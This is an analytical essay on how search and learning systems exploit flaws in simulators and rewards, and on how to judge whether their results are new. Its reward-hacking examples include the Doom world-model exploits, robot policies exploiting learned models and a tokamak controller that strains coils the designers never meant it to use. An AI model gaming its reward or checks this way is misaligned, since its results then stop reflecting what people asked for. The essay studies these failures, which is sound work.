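In 2018 OpenAI used the method to train a human-like robot hand, entirely in simulation, to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. With the full set of randomisations, the physical hand achieved a median of 13 successful rotations in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. With none, the median was 0, and with every randomisation except that of physical properties, it was 2. The hand and the task stayed the same, so the difference came from the randomisation. That makes the experiment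 unusually useful, even though newer systems perform more impressive feats.

The designer still has to choose what to vary and by how much. If the physical robot has more friction in its joints than any simulated one, training doesn't ensure that the robot will cope. Very wide ranges can make the task too hard to learn, or favour slow and cautious behaviour. Randomising the settings also doesn't correct an error present at every setting. For example, a simulator that creates energy during fast movements will do so whatever the robot's weight.

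### Doom without fireballs

Researchers can also train a neural network to imitate an environment and use the network as the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* with a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters at the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750.

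Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second network used the current numbers, the player's action and a memory of what had happened so far to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. They then evolved a small controller by having it play only inside this learned model.

In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing during some simulated games. It could also make a fireball disappear as it began to form. These movements do not have the same effects in Doom itself. The controller was exploiting a flaw in the simulator that nobody had programmed. The simulator was a neural network trained on random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play seldom reaches, and evolution favoured controllers that reached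 those situations. The controller also received the simulator's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

They reduced the problem by making the model less predictable. The second network produces a range of possible next frames with probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how freely the program samples unlikely ones. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 games of the real Doom:

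| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, controllers had nearly perfect scores in the model but did no better than random actions in the real game. Anyone who chose a controller by its score in the model would have picked the worst of the five. No one could tell from the middle column that 1.15 is the best setting, so finding it took trials in the real game.

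The wide ranges reflect how much individual games vary. Over 100 games, the averages at temperatures of 1.00 and 1.15 have standard errors of about 51 and 56, so the gap between 868 and 1,092 is probably not due to chance variation between games. Another training run at the same temperature could still produce a better or worse controller.

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller could get its near-perfect score without an exploit. *World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the monsters failed to fire at this temperature whatever the player did, because the model never switched to a future in which a fireball forms. The score therefore didn't measure the controller's skill. At 1.15, fireballs could behave more erratically than in the real game. A controller that survived them found the real game easier, which explains why its score rose there.

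### Learned models of robots

Roboticists now use learned models, called world models, for tasks that are hard to simulate by hand. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained one on video from a humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. One policy trained in the model learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the box jump into its grasp. Another kept the hand at a distance while the box slid towards it untouched.

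Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the physical robot, where the box did not move, and added the recordings to the model's training data. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5. The final policy lifted the physical box in 8 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A policy trained to imitate human demonstrations succeeded in 7, so the experiment cannot show which method is better. It does show that a policy can learn the task entirely inside a learned model and then perform it on a robot.

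Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, report a less obvious version of the same fault, in which the model predicts a successful grasp but the physical gripper picks up nothing. They say such errors build up because the model bases each prediction on its own earlier ones, and because the policy, as it improves, does things that the model's training data did not include.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a serious error at each step. It gets through 20 steps without a serious error 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), but through 100 steps only 37% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore begin some of the imagined trials close to the critical moment, such as the grasp, instead of at the start. They also retrain the model on new recordings after the policy has changed.

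Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the model as it is and reduce the reward when its predictions look unreliable. A separate network estimates the unreliability, *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy receives

adjusted reward = (1 − α*H*) × reward

With α = 1 and *H* = 0.6, an imagined success earns 40% of its usual reward. The best value of α differed between groups of tasks, so the designers had to tune it. The estimate of *H* is another learned evaluator that a policy could exploit.

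Both groups started with policies that could already do the tasks some of the time, trained them further in a learned model and tested them on physical robots:

| Study and robot | Before | After | Trials of each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Franka arm | 51.1% | 80.0% | 90 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Piper arm | 15.5% | 28.9% | 90 |
| Chen and colleagues, G1 humanoid | 67.5% | 80.0% | 40 |

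The improvement on the Franka arm is far too large to be chance. The humanoid's successes rose from 27 to 32, an increase that could easily be chance, and Chen and colleagues call it preliminary evidence.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows the same trade-off as in Doom. Policies were trained in a learned model of a four-legged robot and checked in a conventional simulator. Without a penalty for uncertainty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited more states where the model's predictions were uncertain. A stronger penalty lowered the reward in the model and narrowed the gap between it and the reward in the simulator.

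Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give one reason why learned models predict success so readily. If the training data contain only one action for each situation, a model can fit them perfectly without learning what a different action would have led to. They took successful recordings, altered the actions, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a model with ordinary additional training rated 80% of 484 verified failures as likely successes. After training on examples of this kind, the figure fell to 30%, with an average of 38% over four training runs.

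But the retrained model also rejected 38% of the actions that really succeeded, up from 31%. On another set of tasks, the models predicted failure for nearly everything, so they rated only 2.5% of failures as successes but also rejected about 99% of the successes. Their low rate of false successes therefore doesn't show that they could tell good actions from bad.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) sets a harder standard by testing whether models reproduce how a policy fails and which changes to the scene make it start failing. The seven models tested showed substantial gaps. This matters for discovery because a model that reproduces failures incorrectly will make some worthless behaviours look like findings.

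Some learned models are less fragile. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recorded play. It practised inside a learned model, never in the game. Obtaining diamonds takes a long series of steps, so the model must have been accurate about many of them.

### Circuits that depended on their surroundings

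A designer could try to avoid the reality gap by scoring every candidate on physical hardware. Adrian Thompson, also at the University of Sussex, did this in 1996 with a chip whose internal connections can be changed by software. He evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. He allowed it 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, the steady signal that most digital circuits use to keep time. Each cell responds in nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every millisecond and every tenth of a millisecond, so it was hard to see how so few cells could tell them apart.

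Evolution produced a working circuit, but it depended on physical details of the chip on which it evolved. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. They presumably influenced their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The same design did not work as well when he loaded it into another part of the chip. The circuit was reliable over the range of about ten degrees Celsius in which it had evolved, and less reliable outside that range.

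Thompson evolved the circuit on a physical chip, so it could not have exploited a simulator error. But he used only one patch of one chip in one room, and the reward did not favour circuits that would work elsewhere. He later evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures, which is randomisation in hardware, and obtained more robust designs.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal, by connecting transistors on a special circuit board. Some of the circuits scored well without generating a signal. They picked up and amplified radio waves, apparently from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna. These circuits would stop working in a room without the computers.

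Bird and Layzell had not supplied an antenna or thought of the computers as part of the experiment, so any specification they could have written would have left both out. The result was useless as an oscillator but good as a discovery, because the search had found a way to sense something in the room without being given any means of doing so. Lehman and colleagues count evolved hardware of this kind as digital evolution, because the evolving design is stored and copied in a computer even when the trials are physical.

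### An antenna in orbit and coils under strain

Evolved designs can also work far from where people developed them. In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, the Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Each candidate was a set of instructions for bending wire, and a simulator calculated how well the antenna would send and receive in the required directions. The winning designs looked like bent paper clips. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit, the engineers changed the scoring to match the new requirements, and the search produced a new shape within about a month.

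The engineers specified the frequencies, the directions and the use of bent wire, but not the bends themselves. The design worked outside the simulator because physicists understand currents in thin wires very well, so the simulator was accurate for nearly any shape the search could produce. A workshop could also make those shapes, unlike the evolved lens that was more than 20 metres thick.

In the other case, a strategy worked outside the simulator, but its users asked never to see it again. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic coils to confine plasma, the extremely hot gas needed for nuclear fusion. Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, used a simulator to train a controller for the center's tokamak and published the results in 2022. Dharna and colleagues quote a 2023 interview in which Martin Riedmiller, one of the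 lead researchers, recalled that the physicists were in awe when the first controller held the plasma stable for two seconds, which they had thought impossible.

The controller had kept the plasma stable partly by using coils that were there for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. According to Riedmiller, the physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again, for fear of breaking the tokamak. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and the new version also worked.

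The controller worked on the plasma in Lausanne as it had in the simulator, so its strategy did not depend on a software error. This did not show that the strategy was desirable. The specification had no penalty for straining the machine, and the controller passed the physical test because that test, like the reward, measured the state of the plasma. People who knew the machine were needed to recognize the problem.

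In general, testing whether a result transfers can expose simulator exploits but not reward exploits, which don't depend on errors in the simulator. In another of Amigo and colleagues' experiments, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. One learning method settled on repeatedly approaching the cube and backing away to collect a small reward each time, which a physical robot could do just as well in a laboratory.

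### When transfer fails or does not apply

A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the solution may have exploited an error in the simulator, or the simulator may have been too poor to train any good solution. Amigo and colleagues showed the second possibility when they repeated their three robot tasks with a smaller, less accurate learned model. Every resulting policy failed all ten attempts on the physical robots, while the main method succeeded eight or nine times out of ten on each task. Someone who had seen only the weaker model's results might have concluded that robots cannot learn these skills in a learned model.

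Researchers can look for the cause by sending the same commands to the simulator and the robot and finding where the two motions diverge. If they differ during ordinary movements, the simulator is inaccurate in general. If they match until the box jumps into the hand, the policy is exploiting a specific error in the simulator. Researchers can also take a controller that already works on the robot and run it in the simulator. If it fails there, the simulator may have been giving low scores to good solutions as well as high scores to bad ones.

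Some results have no physical counterpart to test. The rules of Go define the whole problem, so testing AlphaGo's 37th move required only strong opponents. In mathematics, a person or a separate program can check a construction or a proof step by step, which guards against faults in the software that found it. The programs that evolved in Avida run only on its simulated processor, but anyone can work through one by hand and confirm that it computes EQU.

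## Criteria for calling a result new

A result can work outside the simulator, or pass a check by hand, and still have been known for decades. It can be new to the system that produced it, new to the people who built the system, absent from the material the system learned from, or new to everyone. A claim of novelty means little unless it specifies which of these applies.

### New to whom

The philosopher Margaret Boden drew the best-known distinction between two senses of "new" in her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the mind that has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A pupil who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is psychologically but not historically creative. Boden was mainly interested in how minds come up with ideas, and for that purpose the pupil is as good an example as the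 first person to prove the theorem.

Psychological novelty, which requires only that a result be new to the system that produced it, is a weak test for a search. Nearly everything produced by a program that starts from random candidates meets it. The computer scientist Graeme Ritchie proposed a more useful test, which compares results with the inspiring set, the existing examples that guided the people who built the program, whether they stored the examples in it or only had them in mind.

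Ritchie's criteria for creative programs use proportions like those in the following example. Suppose a team studies 50 riddles, the inspiring set, and then writes a program that produces 200. If 40 of the 200 are in the inspiring set, 80% of the output lies outside it. If judges think 24 of the other 160 are good, only 12% of the output is both outside the set and good.

Novelty alone is easy to achieve, since a random string of 28 letters has almost certainly never appeared in print. Lehman and colleagues therefore adopt what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, which requires an invention to be effective as well as original. Whether an invention is effective depends on the standard it is compared with. An evolved lens more than 20 metres thick met the formal requirements but was of no use to anyone who wanted to make a lens.

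### The tenth dimension

The results of a computer search for quantum optics experiments count as new under some of these criteria but not others. The search concerned entanglement, a link between particles that makes their measured properties match in ways that those of unlinked particles could not. Mario Krenn, the physicist who wrote the program, explains the dimension of entanglement with colours. Two photons with 2-dimensional entanglement might both be red or both be green, and a third dimension adds the possibility that both are blue. The program used orbital angular momentum rather than colour. This property is related to the twist of a light beam and comes in whole-number steps.

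*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes the program, Melvin. The researchers gave it rules for how beam splitters, mirrors, prisms, holograms and other laboratory parts change a photon's state. Melvin placed parts at random in six light paths, which allowed about 10¹⁵ arrangements. It calculated the state each arrangement would produce and kept those with the kind of entanglement the researchers wanted. In about 150 hours on a laptop, it found 51 experiments that would create states entangled in different ways.

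Melvin could also add a successful arrangement to the set of parts it could use. Without this ability, it found no solution in 250 hours to a related task, which required moving photons through a cycle of three states. With it, Melvin succeeded within three hours in each of ten runs. The later solutions therefore depended on parts that Melvin itself had found.

Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that in March 2014 he let the program use two crystals, each able to emit a pair of photons with 3-dimensional entanglement. He assumed it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, it had found a state with 10. After discussing the result with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, for several days, he concluded that the program had rediscovered a technique from a well-known experiment of the early 1990s, which he had not known about.

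In that experiment, Xingyu Zou, Lijun Wang and Leonard Mandel used two crystals and arranged for a photon pair to come from either one. A pair from the first crystal takes paths a and b, and a pair from the second takes c and d. If nothing reveals which crystal emitted the pair, its state is a superposition of both possibilities:

(|a⟩|b⟩ + |c⟩|d⟩)/√2

The three physicists then lined up path b with path d, so that a photon there gave no clue to its origin. The state became

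(|a⟩ + |c⟩)|d⟩/√2

and the partner photon was in a superposition of paths a and c. Krenn's limit of 9 had assumed that each crystal emits one pair. According to Dharna and colleagues, the program's arrangement let either crystal emit all the photons and hid which one had done so. The photons' origin then became a further property that could be entangled.

The 2015 paper does not fully match this account. It includes a 10-dimensional experiment, but in that design one unmixed path rules out the cases in which both pairs come from the same crystal. It also explains that anything above 6 dimensions requires shifting the angular momentum of one crystal's photons relative to the other's, and it doesn't mention a limit of 9. Krenn may have been remembering another of the program's solutions, or the explanation may have become simpler over the years. The rediscovery has better support. In *Entanglement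 by Path Identity* (2016), Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues state that they found their technique by analysing the program's output, and they trace its central idea to the experiment by Zou, Wang and Mandel.

They also explain that, as far as they knew, nobody had investigated overlapping paths as a way to create entanglement. Suppose the first crystal emits two horizontally polarised photons and the second emits two vertically polarised ones. Neither pair is entangled. If both photons' paths overlap so that the pair's origin is hidden, the result is the entangled state (|H,H⟩ + |V,V⟩)/√2. With suitable shifts between them, *d* crystals are enough for *d*-dimensional entanglement.

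The example with two crystals was already a common way to make entangled photons, as Krenn and his co-authors point out. Physicists had been using a special case without recognising the general method. Whether the result was new therefore depends on how broadly we describe it:

| Description of the result | New to the program | New to Krenn | New to physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding which crystal a photon came from | Yes | Yes | No, physicists published it in 1991 |
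| Using this to create high-dimensional entanglement | Yes | Yes | Apparently yes |
| A general method for many kinds of entangled state | The program did not formulate it | Yes | Apparently yes, apart from special cases |

The 1991 technique was outside Melvin's inspiring set, because Krenn could not have been guided by an experiment he did not know about. Melvin therefore rediscovered a technique that was new to Krenn but already known in physics. Its use for high-dimensional entanglement, however, seems to have been historically new.

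The result was also effective. The program calculated each state with exact algebra and used only parts available in a laboratory. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reported a laboratory experiment using the method.

Krenn says none of the paper's co-authors invented its theoretical idea and they only analysed what the computer had shown them. This gives the program too much credit, because it produced particular arrangements and people worked out the principle. They also noticed that the number of ways to combine one, two, three and four photon sources was 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They found the sequence in an online encyclopedia, where it counts the ways of dividing certain graphs, or networks, into sets of pairs. This led them to describe quantum experiments as graphs, which they now use to design new experiments.

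Other tricks that Melvin found were new only relative to the parts it was given. Some experiments required dimming a beam by half, but the researchers had not supplied the filters that physicists normally use for this, so Melvin used a beam splitter and discarded half the light. Krenn had not specified this substitute, but a physicist who had a filter would not need it.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

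Another rediscovery has a simpler history because the earlier result was recent and easy to identify. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other player scores −3. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but in a repeated game players can reward or punish each other's earlier choices.

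In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that one player can force a fixed linear relationship between the two average scores. A player can use this for extortion, by taking most of any improvement over mutual defection. The following strategy takes three times as much as it leaves to the opponent:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
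| Only the extortioner cooperated | 30% |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

Against someone who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in five rounds out of seven. It averages about −0.71 per round, while the opponent averages about −1.57. The extortioner therefore gains about 1.29 over the −2 that each would get from mutual defection, and the opponent gains about 0.43. An opponent who always defects ends up with −2, so giving in to the extortion yields a higher score than resisting it.

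Lu and colleagues trained a program, M-FOS, against opponents that were also learning. It picked a strategy for each of 100 successive games and was rewarded for its total score over all of them, so it could gain by influencing how its opponent learned. Against a simple learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its opponent −2.14. This was harsher than extortion, which cannot push a player below −2 if that player is willing to defect every time. M-FOS was switching between extortion and outright defection, and the simple learner adapted too slowly to protect itself.

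The researchers then built an opponent that could see M-FOS's next strategy and calculate the best reply. M-FOS averaged −0.71 against it, with a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion. Lu and colleagues believe M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to find extortion. The result can still be called a rediscovery, because their claim compares M-FOS with other algorithms, not with people. The result also seems repeatable, since all the opponent-shaping methods tested on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) arrived at extortion-like strategies.

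Dharna and colleagues remark that if history had gone slightly differently, M-FOS could have found extortion before any person did. The strategy could have appeared first in a computer, but Lu and colleagues recognised it because they already knew the theory and could compare the players' scores with the straight line it predicts. Without Press and Dyson's theory, they might have seen only a program that was good at exploiting its opponents. Press and Dyson also proved what extortion does against every opponent, whereas M-FOS produced examples against a few.

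### New moves in old games

Go and poker have long histories and many expert players, which makes it easier to find out what people already knew. Even so, AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol is hard to classify. By that stage of a game, the position has almost certainly never occurred before, so any legal move would be trivially new. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, which was a familiar type of move, but professionals were surprised by the judgement that a shoulder hit on the fifth line could be good.

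AlphaGo, trained partly on human games, estimated the chance that a person would play move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol at about 1 in 10,000. This measures the move's novelty relative to the training data, but a terrible blunder could have an equally low probability. AlphaGo's victory in that game is only modest evidence that the move was good, because it won four of the match's five games and would probably have won this one with a more ordinary move too.

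The joseki that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer are better evidence because it had already learned the human ones and compared both kinds over a great many games. Even so, a pattern that suits a superhuman player might be too difficult for people to use well.

In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate the quality of each move. Human decisions became significantly better after such programs appeared. Moves that nobody had previously recorded in the same situation also became more common and more closely associated with good play. Because a program judged the quality, players who copied computer moves would also have scored well. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people learned something useful from the programs than that they became more inventive.

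A strategy can also be new to strong players even though weak players have long used it. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals while making enormous bets, sometimes around 100 times the size of the pot. Noam Brown, who led its development, told an interviewer that bad players had always made such bets for no reason, so experts associated them with bad play. Libratus's play showed something new, that these bets work well when made with the right mixture of strong and weak hands, and professionals began using them more often.

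### Testing novelty and teaching grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to measure novelty in chess by studying AlphaZero, which had learned without human games. They searched its neural network for concepts, which they defined as patterns in the network's internal numbers that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along the lines it rejected. To avoid elementary concepts, they used positions where the fully trained program and a slightly weaker version disagreed about the best move.

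Many of these patterns could be accidents of a single position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether they could teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the right move in positions involving it. They trained this earlier version on examples of the pattern and tested it on new positions. A useful pattern should help it more than the same amount of training on unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the patterns.

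They then collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main patterns of activity from each. Their score for a concept was

novelty = error in rebuilding it from human-game patterns − error in rebuilding it from AlphaZero-game patterns

The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive regardless of how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test and 17 or 18 passed both tests.

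A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than the human games do when AlphaZero's network represents both sets of games. This is reasonable evidence of novelty, but players might know an idea and rarely get a chance to use it, and the sample was a small fraction of recorded chess. Schut and colleagues therefore took the concepts to four leading grandmasters.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles and finally attempted new ones. The correct answer was whatever AlphaZero would play. The published percentages imply these numbers of solved puzzles:

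| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's positions and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, though one did so by only one puzzle. The two sets of puzzles differed and may not have been equally hard. The grandmasters might also have learned that AlphaZero tends to choose unusual moves, without learning the particular concepts. The experiments on the student network could separate these effects because they included training on unrelated positions. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have provided the same check.

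The players' comments add some support, since they described some ideas as "something new" and "not natural". In one puzzle, AlphaZero used its bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that people have long done this, but they think the novelty may lie in the follow-up, where AlphaZero could give up its queen for a lasting positional advantage instead of an immediate attack. As with the quantum experiment, the result seems to have been a new combination of familiar parts.

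### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Schut and colleagues required concepts to be both new and teachable. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build a general definition of open-endedness from a similar pair of requirements. They apply it to a system that keeps producing artifacts and an observer who tries to predict them. The artifacts might be aircraft designs or the successive strategies of a program learning Go.

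The observer has seen the artifacts up to time *t* and predicts the one that will appear at a later time *T*. The observer's error is ℓ(*t*, *T*), and E[ ] means the average over chance. The system is novel if

for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

In words, an observer who stops learning at any point will always meet something later that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if

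for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

This means seeing more of the earlier artifacts always helps the observer predict a given later one. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for that observer if it meets both conditions.

A television showing random noise does not meet the criteria, because once the observer has learned how often each shade appears, the noise never becomes harder to predict. A television that keeps switching between unrelated kinds of noise also fails, because it shows the observer new things but nothing learned from earlier channels helps with the next. Hughes and colleagues say the successive versions of AlphaGo meet the criteria because they kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. They cite Shin's study as evidence that people can improve their results against AlphaGo, but the study measured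 the quality of professionals' moves, so it supports this only indirectly.

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness depends heavily on the observer. In their example of a system that designs aircraft, a mouse could not learn from the designs, and an alien who already knew everything about aircraft would not find them new, but an engineering student might find them new and learn from them. The definition also depends on the period considered. An agent called AdA learned an increasing variety of tasks in a simulated world, but its novelty levelled off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended only over that period.

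A simple counterexample shows how much work the choice of observer has to do. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin again and again, moving a dot one step right for heads and one step left for tails. The observer tries to predict the dot's position, and the error is the square of the distance between the prediction and the truth. The best prediction is that the dot will stay where it was last seen, which gives an average error of

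E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] = *T* − *t*

An observer who has watched the dot for 10 steps predicts step 20 with an average error of 10 and step 30 with an average error of 20. The system counts as novel because the error grows for later steps. After 15 steps of watching, the error for step 20 falls to 5, so the system also counts as learnable. The dot meets both conditions forever, but nobody would say the program keeps making discoveries.

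Hughes and colleagues could reply that no sensible observer would care about the position of the dot. In their definition, the error measure reflects what the observer finds interesting. The observer must choose it without knowing the system, which prevents some cheating, but squared distance is an ordinary choice that anyone might make in advance. The definition therefore leaves the observer to judge whether a result is valuable, whereas the standard definition of creativity explicitly requires results to be effective.

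### When the answer may be in the training data

A language model's inspiring set includes its entire training text, which may contain much of what people have published. Many models can also search the web while they work. If such a model proves a theorem, it may have found the proof by reasoning, recalled it from a paper, or combined the two.

Searching the training text for the model's exact words would catch copying, but a model can reproduce an argument with different wording and notation, or from a paper in another language. Failing to find a match is therefore weak evidence of novelty. A match doesn't prove that the model used the source, since people often rediscover published results too. Researchers could retrain the model without the relevant papers and see whether it still finds the proof, but retraining a large model would be extremely expensive, and they would first have to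 know which papers to remove.

An idea can also appear in a model's output before people publish it. Dharna and colleagues describe The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose and run experiments and write papers about them. One of its papers suggested studying grokking, a neural network's sudden shift from memorising examples to handling new ones, by measuring how far the network could be compressed. Months later, human researchers independently published effectively the same idea, in more depth and with better execution. The system's version seems to predate this particular paper, but the human version was the more useful contribution. Both may have drawn the idea from the same older literature.

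### Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website that tracks the more than one thousand mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős. In an October 2025 post, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom objected that the model had found existing papers containing the solutions, and Weil deleted the post. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem.

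Even if the solutions were correct, they were not GPT-5's, because other mathematicians had published them first. Bloom didn't know of them, and his website didn't list them. Finding them was useful, since a solution in an obscure paper doesn't help people working on the problem who don't know the paper exists. But Weil had presented a successful literature search as a success at mathematics.

Results from January 2026 had a better claim to novelty. GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, produced a solution to problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously. He added that, as far as anyone knew, the result was not in the literature, although people had found similar results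 with similar proofs.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one Erdős meant. The original wording of problem 728 allowed trivial solutions, so users of Bloom's site had to work out what he had probably intended. A system that proved only the trivial version would have passed Lean's check without answering his question, much as GenProg's empty lists passed a test for sorted output.

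Problem 281 shows how long it can remain unclear whether a result is new. GPT-5.2 produced a proof later that month, and an initial search found no earlier solution. Then a contributor to the site noticed that the answer follows from combining two much older theorems. Nobody seems to have combined them for this purpose, and the model's proof took a different route. The proof may therefore be new even though the theorems needed to answer the question were already known.

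In 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues used Google's Gemini to examine 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and experts checked the promising answers. Of the 13 problems they settled, five had apparently new solutions by the model and eight already had solutions in the literature. The team concluded that these problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source.

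Feng and colleagues measured how many answers were correct and how many seemed new, so their counts are of little use for assessing the most important problems. Importance depends on what else a result makes possible. A correct and original solution to an obscure problem may never be used, while Melvin rediscovered a technique more than twenty years old and started a productive line of research. Dharna and colleagues write that AI systems have since solved some important open problems autonomously. Specialists can often judge a proof within weeks, but they may need years to learn what further work it makes possible.

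## Human choices during the search and in the report

Krenn's program ran for a week before it reached ten dimensions, and people then spent several days working out how. A specification covers what people fix before a search begins, but they usually keep contributing afterwards. They prepare data, answer the program's questions, change the search when it gets stuck, decide what the output means and choose which runs to publish. A reader who sees only the specification and the result may credit the search with work that people did.

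### AM and the whole numbers

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM (Automated Mathematician) for his doctorate at Stanford and described it in his 1976 thesis. In the early 1980s he told Stephen Wolfram, who was developing mathematical software, that AM had discovered nontrivial theorems. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls being dismissive and asking, "What did you put in? What did you get out?"

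AM only made conjectures from examples and never proved them, so "theorems" was too strong a word. *Creativity* (Rowe and Partridge, 1993), a survey of programs meant to be creative, explains how AM worked. It began with concepts such as sets, lists and ways of combining them. Each concept had slots for its definition, examples and a number called its worth. Rules of thumb, or heuristics, filled in the slots, looked for regularities and created new concepts. AM kept a list of possible tasks, ranked partly by the worth of the concepts involved, and always did the top one next.

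*Results* (1976), a chapter of the thesis, lists the tasks of one run in order. At one point AM had trouble finding examples of equal structures, so it looked for looser versions of equality. Roughly, a program can define two lists as equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of each list is equal. Without the condition about first items, the definition is true of any two lists of the same length. AM produced this concept, Same-size, along with one that compared only first items and some that produced nothing useful.

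AM then used a rule called Canonize to look for a standard form that would be identical for any two collections of the same size. Replacing every item with the symbol T produces such a form, so a collection of three things becomes T, T, T. Collections of Ts can serve as whole numbers, and merging them is addition, since merging T, T with T, T, T gives T, T, T, T, T. AM later reached multiplication by at least three routes, and then divisors. It singled out the numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes.

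The list also records that the user named some of the concepts AM had created, including "Doubling", "Squaring" and "Halving". When AM was too slow at finding square roots, factorisations and divisors, the user supplied better methods. AM already had definitions of all three, so these methods made it faster without giving it new concepts. But the user supplied the methods for factorisations and divisors shortly before AM found the primes, and we can't tell from the list whether AM would have found the primes without them.

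### Ritchie and Hanna's objections

In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program to illustrate a wider problem, that researchers built impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them. In the introduction, reprinted in 1990 in a collection edited by Derek Partridge, Hanna and Graeme Ritchie, who later proposed the inspiring set, complain that the written theory may not match the program in detail. Readers then accept the theory because the program works, although it may work for other reasons.

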